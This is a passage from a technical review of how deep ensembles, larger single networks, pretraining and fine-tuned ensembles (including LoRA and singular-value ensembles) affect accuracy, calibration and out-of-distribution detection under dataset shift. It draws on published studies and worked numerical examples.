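Ensembles stayed on the line relating accuracy before a shift to accuracy after it, as one would expect. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which are not neural networks, also fall on it for several shifts. They offer an explanation for a simple case, in which two classes form bell-shaped clouds in a high-dimensional space and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction. A linear classifier built from the training data alone has no information about that direction, and in many dimensions two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. The shift therefore affects every such classifier in nearly the same way, and accuracy before the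 shift almost determines accuracy after it. Averaging the scores of several linear classifiers produces another linear classifier with no more information about the shift. By the same reasoning, pretraining on other data could move a model off the line, because those data may contain information about the shift.

*Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses almost the same setting to argue for ensembles. It proves that an ensemble's distance from the line is at most the average distance of its members. However, an ensemble can be closer to the line without being above it, and the proof compares the ensemble only with its own members.

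Under some shifts, there is no clear linear relationship between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the shifted data. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, in-distribution accuracy explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy under shift, compared with 93% for noise with the same statistical structure as the images. Effective robustness is hard to define in such cases. Under the most severe corruptions, Abe and colleagues could show only that the results of ensembles and single models overlapped heavily.

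### What the comparison holds equal

Abe and colleagues varied the size of the network and kept the training data nearly constant. They trained 13 architectures from scratch on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They also took 78 ImageNet models from Taori and colleagues, who had put models trained on substantially more data in a separate category. The other 137 networks came from Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 collection, which includes networks pretrained on ImageNet, so a few of the 137 may have been trained on outside data. The results are therefore good evidence that a larger network can replace an ensemble, but they provide almost no evidence about broad pretraining.

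A single network that matches an ensemble's performance may still need more storage and compute. If WideResNet-18-4 has layers four times as wide as those of ResNet-18, it has about 16 times as many parameters, while the ensemble it matched has only four times as many. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training one network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward, and that a fixed budget may decide the choice. They still call ensembling a reliable way to improve a network.

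This also explains why the results of Abe and colleagues don't contradict those of Ovadia and colleagues, whose wide-network control never matched the ensemble's accuracy. Abe and colleagues show what to expect from a single network that does match it, but not that any particular increase in size will produce such a network.

A further complication is that equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equally good probabilities. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compares one ResNet-18 with a deep ensemble of the same architecture on the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images:

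| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ResNet-18 | 55.8% | 2.545 | 0.323 |
| Deep ensemble | 57.5% | 1.682 | 0.206 |

The small network and the ensemble are less than two percentage points apart in accuracy, but the ensemble's probabilities are far better. A larger network that matched only the ensemble's accuracy could be as overconfident as the small network. The trend lines in the 2022 study avoid this problem because they compare each metric in distribution with the same metric under shift. A single model with the ensemble's in-distribution NLL has about the same NLL as the ensemble under shift. Anyone replacing an ensemble should therefore compare NLL or the Brier score as well as accuracy.

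### Why averaging resembles widening

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a version of the equivalence for random feature models. Such a model calculates D random functions of the input, called features, and learns only how to weight them:

h(x) = (1/√D) × [θ₁φ(ω₁, x) + … + θ_D φ(ω_D, x)]

The random numbers ω define the features and stay fixed, while training chooses the weights θ. This is like a neural network in which only the last layer is trained. The model is overparameterized when it has more features than training examples. Many settings of θ then fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest of them. In an ensemble, each member has its own random features and trains on the same data, much as the members of a deep ensemble start from different weights.

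The main theorem compares the average of infinitely many overparameterized models of fixed width with a single model that has infinitely many features. Dern and colleagues write the ensemble's prediction as the single model's prediction plus a remainder, then prove that the remainder is zero on average. The two predictions are therefore the same for every input, and so under any dataset shift, however wide the ensemble members are, as long as they are overparameterized.

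A similar argument applies to real ensembles, which are finite. Suppose predictions from models with 200 features vary around the infinite-width prediction with a variance of 0.04. Averaging five independent models cuts this to 0.04 / 5 = 0.008. The variance of a single model falls roughly in proportion to its width, so one model with 1,000 features also has a variance of about 0.008. The ensemble and the larger model both have 1,000 learned weights, and they have the same average prediction and about the same variance, so they should have about the same squared error.

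Dern and colleagues also found this pattern in experiments on a dataset of California house prices, where ensembles of small neural networks had roughly the same error as single networks with the same total number of parameters. A small penalty on the weights breaks the exact equality, but the gap grows at most in proportion to the penalty. When the penalty was tuned optimally, Ruben and colleagues also found little advantage for ensembles over larger single models (*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, 2024).

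The equivalence fails for models with fewer features than training examples. Averaging those models has a smoothing effect that widening them does not reproduce, which helps explain why ensembles became popular when models were small. The theorem also assumes fixed features and a numerical output, whereas deep classifiers learn their features. It therefore explains why the 2022 results are plausible, but does not show that they must hold for every large network.

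The same theorem implies that the members' average prediction equals that of the infinite-width model, so their disagreement, measured as variance, is the expected squared difference between one member and that model. It therefore measures how much the prediction would change with more capacity, which agrees with the correlations that Abe and colleagues found on individual images. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance is also proportional to the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, which gives it a Bayesian interpretation. With the features that a common kind of neural unit produces, the two variances can differ substantially, depending on the input.

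*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) makes a related point with an ensemble of linear models that have more weights than training examples. Training never changes the part of the weights that the data leave undetermined, so each member keeps its random starting values there. If those values have a standard deviation of α, the ensemble's variance for an input is α² times the squared length of the part of the input that lies outside the span of the training inputs. The exact Bayesian variance is the same expression with the prior's standard deviation τ in place of α. If α is half of τ, the ensemble's variance is a quarter of the exact Bayesian variance.

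That is a serious fault if someone needs the actual amount of uncertainty. But in this example the two variances differ only by a constant factor, so they rank all inputs in the same order, and the ranking may be all that matters for choosing which inputs to have labelled next. The random-feature results show that this agreement can fail in more complex models.

Disagreement also leaves out uncertainty about how predictions would have changed with a different sample of data, because all the members train on the same dataset. In an experiment on taxi data, *Position* (2025) compared an ensemble's variance with a reference that included this uncertainty, and the ensemble's variance was too low for about 80% of the predictions. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) finds that disagreement between language models shrinks slowly as the models grow, and it treats this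 disagreement as only the visible part of epistemic uncertainty.

### Why forcing disagreement hurts large networks

If averaging gains exactly as much as the members disagree, training them to disagree more might improve the ensemble. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on 574 ensembles by adding a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalized disagreement, depending on its sign. They tried four versions of the term on small networks, such as ResNet-8, and larger ones, such as ResNet-18.

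Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. It made 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 followed the same pattern. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18s was 71.49% accurate with ordinary training, 71.10% with a moderate reward for disagreement and 70.16% with a strong one. With a penalty for disagreement, 74% of 149 ensembles of large networks did as well or better.

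This happens because an ensemble's loss is the average loss of its members minus the gain from disagreement, and the reward for disagreement affects both terms. Large networks classify most images correctly and confidently. Suppose four members all give the true label a probability of 0.99, for an NLL of 0.01. They can't disagree much unless at least one becomes less confident. If one drops to 0.69, the ensemble's probability falls to 0.915 and its NLL rises to 0.09. Disagreement would help only on images that the ensemble gets wrong, and a training method that could identify those images would already be a perfect error detector. Abe and colleagues examined the images where the reward had increased disagreement most and found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly.

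Small networks make more mistakes and are less confident, so they have more to gain when ensemble members are forced to disagree. The explanation also predicts that large networks will benefit from forced disagreement when they estimate a number, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Further experiments confirmed this.

Ensemble members can also be made to disagree without directly making them worse, for instance by combining different architectures. Abe and colleagues assembled more than 1,000 such ensembles from networks of similar performance. For members of a given quality, mixed ensembles did slightly better than ensembles of one architecture. But using better members helped much more, even though the best networks made nearly identical predictions. This was true on the original test sets and on CINIC-10 and corrupted ImageNet images.

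Model size seems to determine which strategy works. When Abe and colleagues made the ensemble members wider or deeper, disagreement among the members first rose and then fell, while the ensemble kept improving. For random feature classifiers, disagreement peaked at about the size where they could fit the training data perfectly. Theisen and colleagues, in *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023), likewise found that ensembling helps less beyond that size.

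## How much does pretraining by itself improve uncertainty under shift?

Unlike making a network larger, pretraining gives it more data to learn from, but in 2018 it wasn't clear that this had a lasting benefit. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained networks to locate objects in photographs from COCO, a dataset with 118,000 training images. Some networks started from random weights and others from weights pretrained on ImageNet. After a typical amount of training, the pretrained network had an average precision of 40.3, and the randomly initialized one had 36.8. After three times as much training, the pretrained network scored 41.1 and the other scored 41.3. He and colleagues concluded that pretraining speeds up training but doesn't necessarily improve the final accuracy or reduce overfitting.

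Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, accepted this claim about accuracy but denied that it extends to uncertainty. They pretrained a convolutional network on ImageNet images shrunk to the size of CIFAR images, then fine-tuned it for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They also used Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and for that test they removed the same 200 classes from the pretraining data. The comparison networks trained from scratch for 100 epochs. Calibration error here is the root mean square gap between confidence and accuracy:

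| Dataset | AUROC, from scratch | AUROC, pretrained | Calibration error, from scratch | Calibration error, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 94.5% | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.4% | 83.1% | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 71.8% | 73.9% | 8.5% | 4.2% |

The AUROC figures are averages over several kinds of unfamiliar input, such as random noise, textures and photographs of places. The calibration figures come from ordinary test images, so they don't show that pretrained networks stay calibrated under shift. AUROC improved least on Tiny ImageNet, where pretraining had not included the task's own classes. Calibration error still halved there, so that benefit doesn't depend on pretraining on the same classes.

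Hendrycks and colleagues also gave random labels to a share of the training images. They varied the share from 0 to 100% and measured the area under the test error curve, which amounts to the average error across those noise levels. Pretraining reduced it from 28.7% to 15.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.4% to 39.1% on CIFAR-100. The gain on CIFAR-10 didn't require related classes in the pretraining data. When they removed 153 such classes from ImageNet, the area was 14.5%, slightly better than before. Pretraining on photographs of places gave 19.3%, still far below the 28.7% without pretraining.

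Part of the gain may come from shorter training. A network that trains for a long time on wrong labels eventually memorizes them, and the pretrained networks trained for only 10 epochs. Shorter training could also help calibration, because a network that already classifies its training images correctly can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident. If so, the faster learning that He and colleagues attributed to pretraining is itself useful for uncertainty. The 2019 experiments can't separate this effect from that of better features, because the two groups of networks trained for different lengths of time.

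But accuracy alone can't explain all the results. In a test with tiny image changes designed to fool the network, the pretrained and unpretrained networks had almost the same accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, 87.1% and 87.3%. On the altered images, the pretrained network was right 57.4% of the time and the unpretrained one 45.8%. This is a special case, because both pretraining and fine-tuning used images altered in this way.

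### Early results on unfamiliar images and text

A network trained on CIFAR-100 can easily detect photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar, because they look nothing like most CIFAR images. Detecting that a CIFAR-10 image belongs to none of its classes is much harder, because both datasets contain small photographs of animals and vehicles. The best AUROC on this harder task was previously about 85%. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) tested vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

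The best model's AUROC was 92% using the largest softmax probability as the score and 96% using the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance is how far an image's internal features are from the centre of the nearest class, adjusted for how widely the features usually spread in each direction. The researchers tried the task themselves and estimated human performance at about 96%.

Pretraining doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the type of network changed too. A small convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-21k reached an AUROC of only 82%, below the earlier record, and a larger one reached 90%. The kind of pretraining also mattered. A transformer pretrained without labels reached 88.8%. One pretrained with labels reached 93.1%, even though the researchers stopped its fine-tuning early to match the first transformer's accuracy. Two pretrained models can therefore be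 equally accurate and still differ in how well they detect unfamiliar inputs.

The CIFAR-10 images were not truly unfamiliar either, because ImageNet has many related classes and this experiment had no version with those classes removed. The same paper also tests CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match 400 million images from the internet with their captions. CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning by comparing each one with a list of class names. When the list contained only the CIFAR-100 names, its AUROC was 69.5%. Adding the CIFAR-10 names raised it to 94.7%. CLIP could evidently recognize the CIFAR-10 objects, but its probabilities were a poor guide to which images were unfamiliar until the list included those objects.

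In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues compared early pretrained language models such as BERT and RoBERTa with older methods. They trained each model to judge whether a film review was positive, then mixed in other kinds of text. They flagged any text for which the model's confidence fell below a threshold, set the threshold to catch 95% of the other texts, and counted how many reviews were flagged by mistake. When the other texts were newsgroup posts, nearly all the reviews were flagged with the older models, because these models were often more confident about posts on motorcycles or computer hardware than about film reviews. The pretrained models always did better than chance, though their confidence scores for reviews and other texts still overlapped.

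Pretrained models also lost less accuracy under shift. On a sentence-similarity task, an older recurrent network's performance fell by more than 35% on text from a new source, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. Making the pretrained models larger did not shrink the performance gap between familiar and shifted text, but RoBERTa, which was trained on more varied data than BERT, was more robust. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because GloVe, an older method that learns a fixed representation for each word, was trained on about 840 billion words or word pieces, and BERT on only about 3 billion.

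### What broad data can supply and averaging cannot

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, give a simple account of what pretraining can do that averaging can't. They consider logistic regression, a classifier whose logit is a weighted sum of the input features. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a combination of the training inputs. It therefore can't change them in a direction perpendicular to every training input. If training starts from weights w₀, it ends at

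w = w* + (the part of w₀ perpendicular to all the training inputs)

where w* depends only on the training data.

Suppose a model tells dogs from cats with the logit 2a + vb, where the correct value of v is 1. Feature b is 0 in every training photograph because all of them were taken by day, so training never changes v. For a night photograph with a = 1 and b = −3, the correct logit is −1 and the probability of a dog is 0.27. An ensemble of two models with random starting values for v of 0.5 and −0.5 gives logits of 0.5 and 3.5, and the corresponding probabilities, 0.62 and 0.97, average 0.80. A model pretrained on photographs that include night scenes might start with v close to 1, and fine-tuning on daytime photographs would not change it.

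The ensemble's disagreement is a useful warning that the photograph is unusual. But random starting values contain no information about night scenes, so averaging over more of them can't recover the correct v. Pretraining can supply that information if the broad data contain it. Full fine-tuning of a deep network changes the features as well as their weights, so the theorem suggests what to expect from such networks but doesn't prove it.

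Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea by measuring effective robustness on altered versions of ImageNet. Pretrained models had substantial effective robustness when the test images were upside down or had a colour tint that never appeared in training. They had almost none when nothing in the test images was new, such as when a tint was associated with particular labels in training but not at test time, or when only the proportions of the classes changed.

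Pretraining can therefore lift a model above the line on which Abe and colleagues found both ensembles and single networks.

### Tracing CLIP's robustness to its data

CLIP was the most striking early example of this improvement. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP lost about 6. CLIP differed from those models in five ways that could explain the smaller loss: the number of images, the kinds of images, learning from captions, text prompts at test time and the training loss. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) separated the effects of these differences.

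To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, one study recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet images from the photo site Flickr. It then trained one model on the images with captions and another on the same images with class labels. Both models followed the same trend under shift, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.

They also ran the test in reverse, with about 15 million varied Flickr images. They trained one model on images and captions, as CLIP does. They trained another on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose text contained exactly one ImageNet class name. The CLIP-style model had 37.9% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% on the shifted datasets, compared with 35.7% and 18.8% for the other model. The two had about the same effective robustness, and both were more robust than models trained on ImageNet.

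Neither changing the prompts nor using similar losses on ImageNet alone helped. Earlier work had already shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, which is evidence against the number of images as the explanation. Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training images explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness. They measured accuracy but not calibration, so their result explains why pretrained models make fewer mistakes under shift, but does not show whether the models' confidence matches how often they are right.

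### Is the shifted data still unfamiliar?

Variety in the pretraining data could help because the network learns more general features. It could also help because data scraped from the web already contains the kinds of images that count as "shifted". Sketches are a new kind of image for a network trained on ImageNet, but probably not for CLIP.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and Rusak (2023) tested whether CLIP does well under shift simply because it had seen near-copies of the test images. They removed images from the training data until the closest matches to the test images were no closer than those in ImageNet. CLIP models retrained on the remaining data did worse on some benchmarks, but their overall performance stayed high.

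Removing near-copies of some sketches leaves many other sketches in the data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore trained a classifier to separate natural photographs from renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art. Using a strict threshold, they estimated that at least 7.9% of a web collection of 200 million images were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet. The data from the 2023 study were still at least 6.4% renditions. A CLIP model trained only on 57 million natural images did noticeably worse on renditions than one trained on the unfiltered mixture, so much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle a new style came from having trained on that style.

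A pretrained model that has already seen sketches will do better for someone whose own shift is from photographs to sketches. But results on the standard benchmarks will be too optimistic about shifts that the web doesn't cover. Familiarity with the test data also explains the 2019 control less well than it explains CLIP. Removing the related classes from ImageNet did no harm in that control, so resistance to label noise didn't depend on familiar content. Better features, shorter training and familiar test data probably all contribute, in proportions that depend on the task.

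### Calibration in newer pretrained models

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compares the calibration of three newer image models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with that of three older ones on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. On ordinary ImageNet images, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated, because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error of 0.094, while an older vision transformer had 81.8% and 0.038.

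Under shift, the order reversed. On ImageNetV2, the newer models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Some of the newer models' drop comes from two errors cancelling, as underconfidence offsets the overconfidence that shift adds. Suppose a model is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 77%, and a shift lowers these figures to 76% and 71%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 5 because accuracy falls more than confidence.

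The cancellation also explains why temperature scaling can worsen calibration under shift. When fitted to clean images, it raises the confidence of an underconfident model, which increases calibration error once a shift has removed the underconfidence. For EVA, it increased ECE by 0.018 at the second-heaviest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the heaviest. Cancellation does not fully explain the newer models' advantage, however. After recalibration on clean images, they still had lower ECE than the older models under severe shift, and their confidence rose less relative to their accuracy.

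This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the newer models also have different designs and training methods, and the older vision transformer had broad pretraining too. Hekler and colleagues say they can't separate these causes, although *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) attributes a similar improvement to pretraining rather than model size.

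### Where pretraining helps little

The benefit shrinks when the task is far from the pretraining data. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained models on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images. Every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, showed the older pattern of ECE rising with the error rate. They infer that the good calibration on ImageNet came from training methods, especially pretraining on huge numbers of similar images.

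Pretraining on data from the right field may not solve this problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, models pretrained on satellite images were no better calibrated than general-purpose ones on clean satellite images, with an average ECE of 0.034 against 0.038, and they were more overconfident under every corruption tested. Their internal features changed less when the images were corrupted, which may be why their confidence stayed high as accuracy fell sharply. This explanation rests only on a correlation across models, and one satellite model had stable features but was the least overconfident of those tested.

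The same study included a baseline with random filters and no pretraining. On clean images, its ECE was 0.039, about the same as the others. When cloud covered the whole image, its ECE was 0.82, compared with 0.32 to about 0.7 for the pretrained models. Pretraining helped, but even the best of these models was badly overconfident. All the models were frozen except for a final layer trained for the task, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

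Bias in the fine-tuning data is a separate problem. Suppose that 90% of the cats in a training set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. A model can learn to classify the animals by background, and it will then fail when the pattern reverses, even though every combination of animal and background appeared in training. The training data determine how the model treats such images, so by the theorem above, better starting weights can't correct the failure.

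ImageNetV2 seems to be a natural example of a shift with little new in it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 55 pretrained models after fine-tuning on ImageNet, including a billion-parameter model pretrained on two billion image-text pairs. None had an effective robustness above 1.8 percentage points on ImageNetV2, though some had much more on sketches. CLIP's smaller loss on ImageNetV2 came without fine-tuning on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective robustness falls almost steadily as fine-tuning proceeds, so adapting a model to a task can undo some of the robustness it gained from pretraining.

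When data are biased, changing the fine-tuning set can improve robustness more than further pretraining. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model to classify hair colour in celebrity portraits, using just 64 examples chosen to remove the bias. This model was more robust than one fine-tuned on the entire original dataset.

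## Does ensembling still help when every member starts from a pretrained model?

Pretraining and averaging improve predictions in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them by fine-tuning several copies of a pretrained model and averaging their predictions. But the members then all start from the same checkpoint, a saved set of pretrained weights, instead of from different random weights. With full fine-tuning, they differ mainly because they see the training examples in a different order.

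The members also inherit the checkpoint's mistakes, which averaging can't remove. Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1 and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. The average of M members then has an error variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/M

If ρ is 0.3, five members reduce the variance to 0.44. If ρ is 0.9, five members reduce it only to 0.92, and no number of members can bring it below 0.9.

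Ensemble members that start from one pretrained checkpoint also split very late in training, so they are likely to stay in one low-loss region. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (2023) tests this by measuring accuracy along the straight line between two fine-tuned members' weights. Accuracy never dropped significantly, so the members were in the same region. On every task, ensembles from one checkpoint were also clearly worse than ensembles from separate pretraining runs.

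This closeness makes "model soups" possible. A soup averages the weights of several fine-tuned models into one network, which takes no more compute to run than a single member. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025) note in *Asymmetric Duos* that soups are often competitive with averaging the same models' predictions. When they are, the ensemble's extra forward passes add little benefit.

### Members with different pretraining

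Few teams can afford to pretrain a large model five times, but they can download models that others have pretrained separately and ensemble those. Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) tested this approach in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* on 19 image tasks with 1,000 training images each. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining were on average 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best ensembles built from one pretrained network. On shifted versions of ImageNet, the advantage was 2.2 points.

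Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, found that the more two models' training methods differ, the less correlated their errors are. Two ImageNet models, each 76.5% accurate, reached 83.4% together. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had gained only about 3 points from five networks that differed in their random seeds. Some of the training methods use different data, so one member may have learned things that were absent from the other's training data.

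### Fine-tuned ensembles under natural shifts

These early studies mostly measured accuracy. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz and colleagues studied calibration on eight tasks with natural shifts:

| Dataset | Task | Classes | What changes at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | Photographs of animals | 17 | Subgroups within each class |
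| Entity30 | Photographs of varied subjects | 30 | Subgroups within each class |
| iCam | Wildlife camera pictures | 182 | Camera locations, frequency of species |
| DomainNet | Photographs of objects | 345 | Sketches, paintings, clip art and other styles |
| CameLyon | Tissue slides | 2 | Hospitals' staining methods |
| CXR | Chest X-rays | 2 | Scanners, patients, frequency of disease |
| RETINA | Diabetic eye disease | 5 | Equipment, countries, frequency of disease |
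| EMBED | Breast density in mammograms | 4 | Scanners |

They trained 420 classifiers, 240 from random weights across six architectures and 180 from large pretrained models, including CLIP and DINOv2 (a vision transformer pretrained without labels). They trained each combination of model and dataset with five different losses, producing a separate classifier for each.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, whichever calibration method was applied. The fine-tuned models also had much better Brier scores, partly because they were more accurate. Two comparisons showed that the calibration advantage came from pretraining and not from size. Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. And of two vision transformers with the same architecture, the one that started from DINOv2's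 weights was better calibrated than the one trained from scratch.

Each ensemble combined three classifiers drawn at random from the trained pool. Under shift, ensembles were better calibrated than their members on average, both for networks trained from scratch and for fine-tuned ones. Ensembles of fine-tuned models were the best calibrated of all, so ensembling still improved calibration after pretraining.

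However, an ensemble could combine CLIP, DINOv2 and a third model with a different kind of pretraining, so the result does not show that fine-tuning CLIP three times would help. The ensemble was also compared with its average member. Averaging predictions can't make the Brier score worse than the members' average, so the improvement in ECE is more informative. A larger pretrained model with the ensemble's accuracy would have been a harder test.

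Temperature scaling each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while scaling the finished ensemble often did better on ordinary test data. This is probably because averaging calibrated members makes the ensemble underconfident. Suppose three members each have an accuracy and an average confidence of 80%. Their ensemble might be right 84% of the time, but its average confidence can't exceed 80%. Scaling the ensemble afterwards would correct this on ordinary test data. Leaving the ensemble underconfident helps under shift, as underconfidence did for Hekler and colleagues' newer models.

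For single models, the best approach was to add some unrelated photographs of textures to the data used for temperature scaling, labeled as equally likely to belong to every class. This makes the scaled predictions less confident. With ensembles it often made calibration worse, perhaps because averaging the members' predictions had already lowered confidence enough.

### A large model with a small partner

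To avoid running several large models, Zhou and colleagues combine a large fine-tuned model with a much smaller one, which can have a different architecture and different pretraining. They add the two models' logits with separate weights:

combined logits = a × (large model's logits) + b × (small model's logits)

They choose a and b to minimize NLL on held-out data. Suppose the large model gives a photograph logits of 3 for beagle and 1 for terrier, and the small model gives 0 and 2. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, the combined logits are 2.4 and 1.4. The prediction is still beagle, but its probability falls from the large model's 0.88 to 0.73.

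In one pairing, the large model has 89 million parameters and is 84.1% accurate on ImageNet, while the small one has 9 million and is 79.7% accurate. The small model adds about 11% to the compute for each prediction. Tests under shift used ImageNetV2 and wildlife photographs from new camera locations. Accuracy improved consistently once the small model added at least 10% to the compute. Learned weights were essential, because weighting two very unequal models equally could make the pair worse than the large model alone.

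The pairs barely improved ECE, since temperature scaling had already calibrated the large models well. They were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones by confidence, which let a selective classifier answer more cases while keeping 98% accuracy. Most of this benefit remained when Zhou and colleagues kept the large model's labels and took only the confidence from the pair, so it did not come only from correcting wrong answers.

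The small models helped even when the large model was a soup. But Zhou and colleagues compared each pair with its large model alone, not with a single model given the extra 10 to 20% of compute. Their results show that adding a small model improves performance for little extra compute, but not that this is the best use of that compute.

### Separate LoRA corrections

Another approach is to keep one pretrained model in memory and give each member its own small set of changes. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) does this with LLaMA-13b, which has 13 billion parameters. The model takes up 25 gigabytes, and each member's LoRA matrices add only 30 megabytes.

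LoRA also brings back some randomness in the starting weights. In each correction BA, A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so the members make identical predictions at first but can learn different corrections. Either random starting values or a random order of examples was enough to make an ensemble useful, but the order contributed more.

Ensembles of five usually improved both accuracy and calibration on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The improvement shrank when Wang and colleagues stopped training early or strongly penalized predictions that differed from the pretrained model's, because both methods keep the members similar. On science and technology questions with only 411 training examples, the ensemble had an NLL of 4.04. Giving each of the four answers a probability of 25% would give an NLL of 1.39, so the ensemble was still extremely overconfident. A strong penalty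 on the size of B prevented this overconfidence, and combining that penalty with ensembling gave the best NLL.

Wang and colleagues tested ensembling under shift by fine-tuning the model on commonsense questions and testing it on academic subjects. Ensembling improved NLL and ECE but did not recover the accuracy the model had lost in fine-tuning.

*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar design to vision transformers. This table shows its results for models fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The AUROC columns measure how well confidence separates CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images and from photographs of house numbers.

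| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, full fine-tuning | 76.6% | 0.145 | 1.181 | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Sixteen, full fine-tuning | 79.8% | 0.100 | 0.745 | 79.0% | 74.8% |
| One, LoRA | 79.6% | 0.014 | 0.671 | 80.0% | 85.9% |
| Sixteen, LoRA | 82.5% | 0.035 | 0.587 | 82.1% | 89.9% |

A single LoRA model was about as accurate as an ensemble of sixteen fully fine-tuned models, and it had better calibration and detection of unfamiliar images. Much of the LoRA ensemble's lead over the ordinary ensemble therefore comes from LoRA. Averaging sixteen LoRA models still improved every metric except expected calibration error (ECE), which rose because the models were already underconfident. Under artificial corruptions, the LoRA ensemble kept higher accuracy and lower ECE than the other methods.

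Extra trainable parameters don't explain the gain from averaging. Mühlematter and colleagues trained one LoRA model with a rank of 128, giving it nearly as many trainable parameters as the whole ensemble. It was only 77.0% accurate and had an ECE of 0.080. This control did not use a larger pretrained model, so it doesn't show whether one could replace the ensemble.

The LoRA members also disagreed more than the fully fine-tuned ones, even though each had far fewer trainable weights. In models trained on skin-lesion images, Mühlematter and colleagues found that full fine-tuning barely changed the main directions in the weight matrices, while LoRA added strong new directions that were nearly perpendicular from one member to the next. So members that start from the same checkpoint can become quite different, depending on the training method.

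LoRA's advantage did not extend to classifying sounds and film reviews, where ordinary ensembles were slightly more accurate. The sixteen-member LoRA ensemble used about a ninth of the memory that the ordinary ensemble used to make predictions, but each image still needed sixteen passes through the network.

### Changing even less

In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) reduce the differences between members further. Their method rewrites each pretrained weight matrix as a product, W = UΣVᵀ. U and V contain fixed directions that all members share, and Σ contains a singular value for each direction, which sets how strongly the layer uses it. Each member has its own singular values. If a pretrained layer has singular values of 3 and 1, one member might have 3.2 and 0.9, and another 2.8 and 1.2. Members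 also have their own biases (constants added to each layer's output) and final layers.

For an eight-member BERT ensemble, this adds about 1% to the number of parameters, compared with 10% for a LoRA ensemble and 700% for an ordinary one. All three use about the same compute per prediction.

The fairest way to measure what averaging adds here is to compare against one model fine-tuned in the same way. Going from one to four members raised accuracy from 91.8% to 95.4% on flowers and from 82.6% to 85.6% on CIFAR-100, but only from 78.4% to 79.5% on textures. NLL improved on all three. The ordinary ensemble is a weak baseline on textures, where it was only 65.4% accurate because full fine-tuning had worked badly even for one network.

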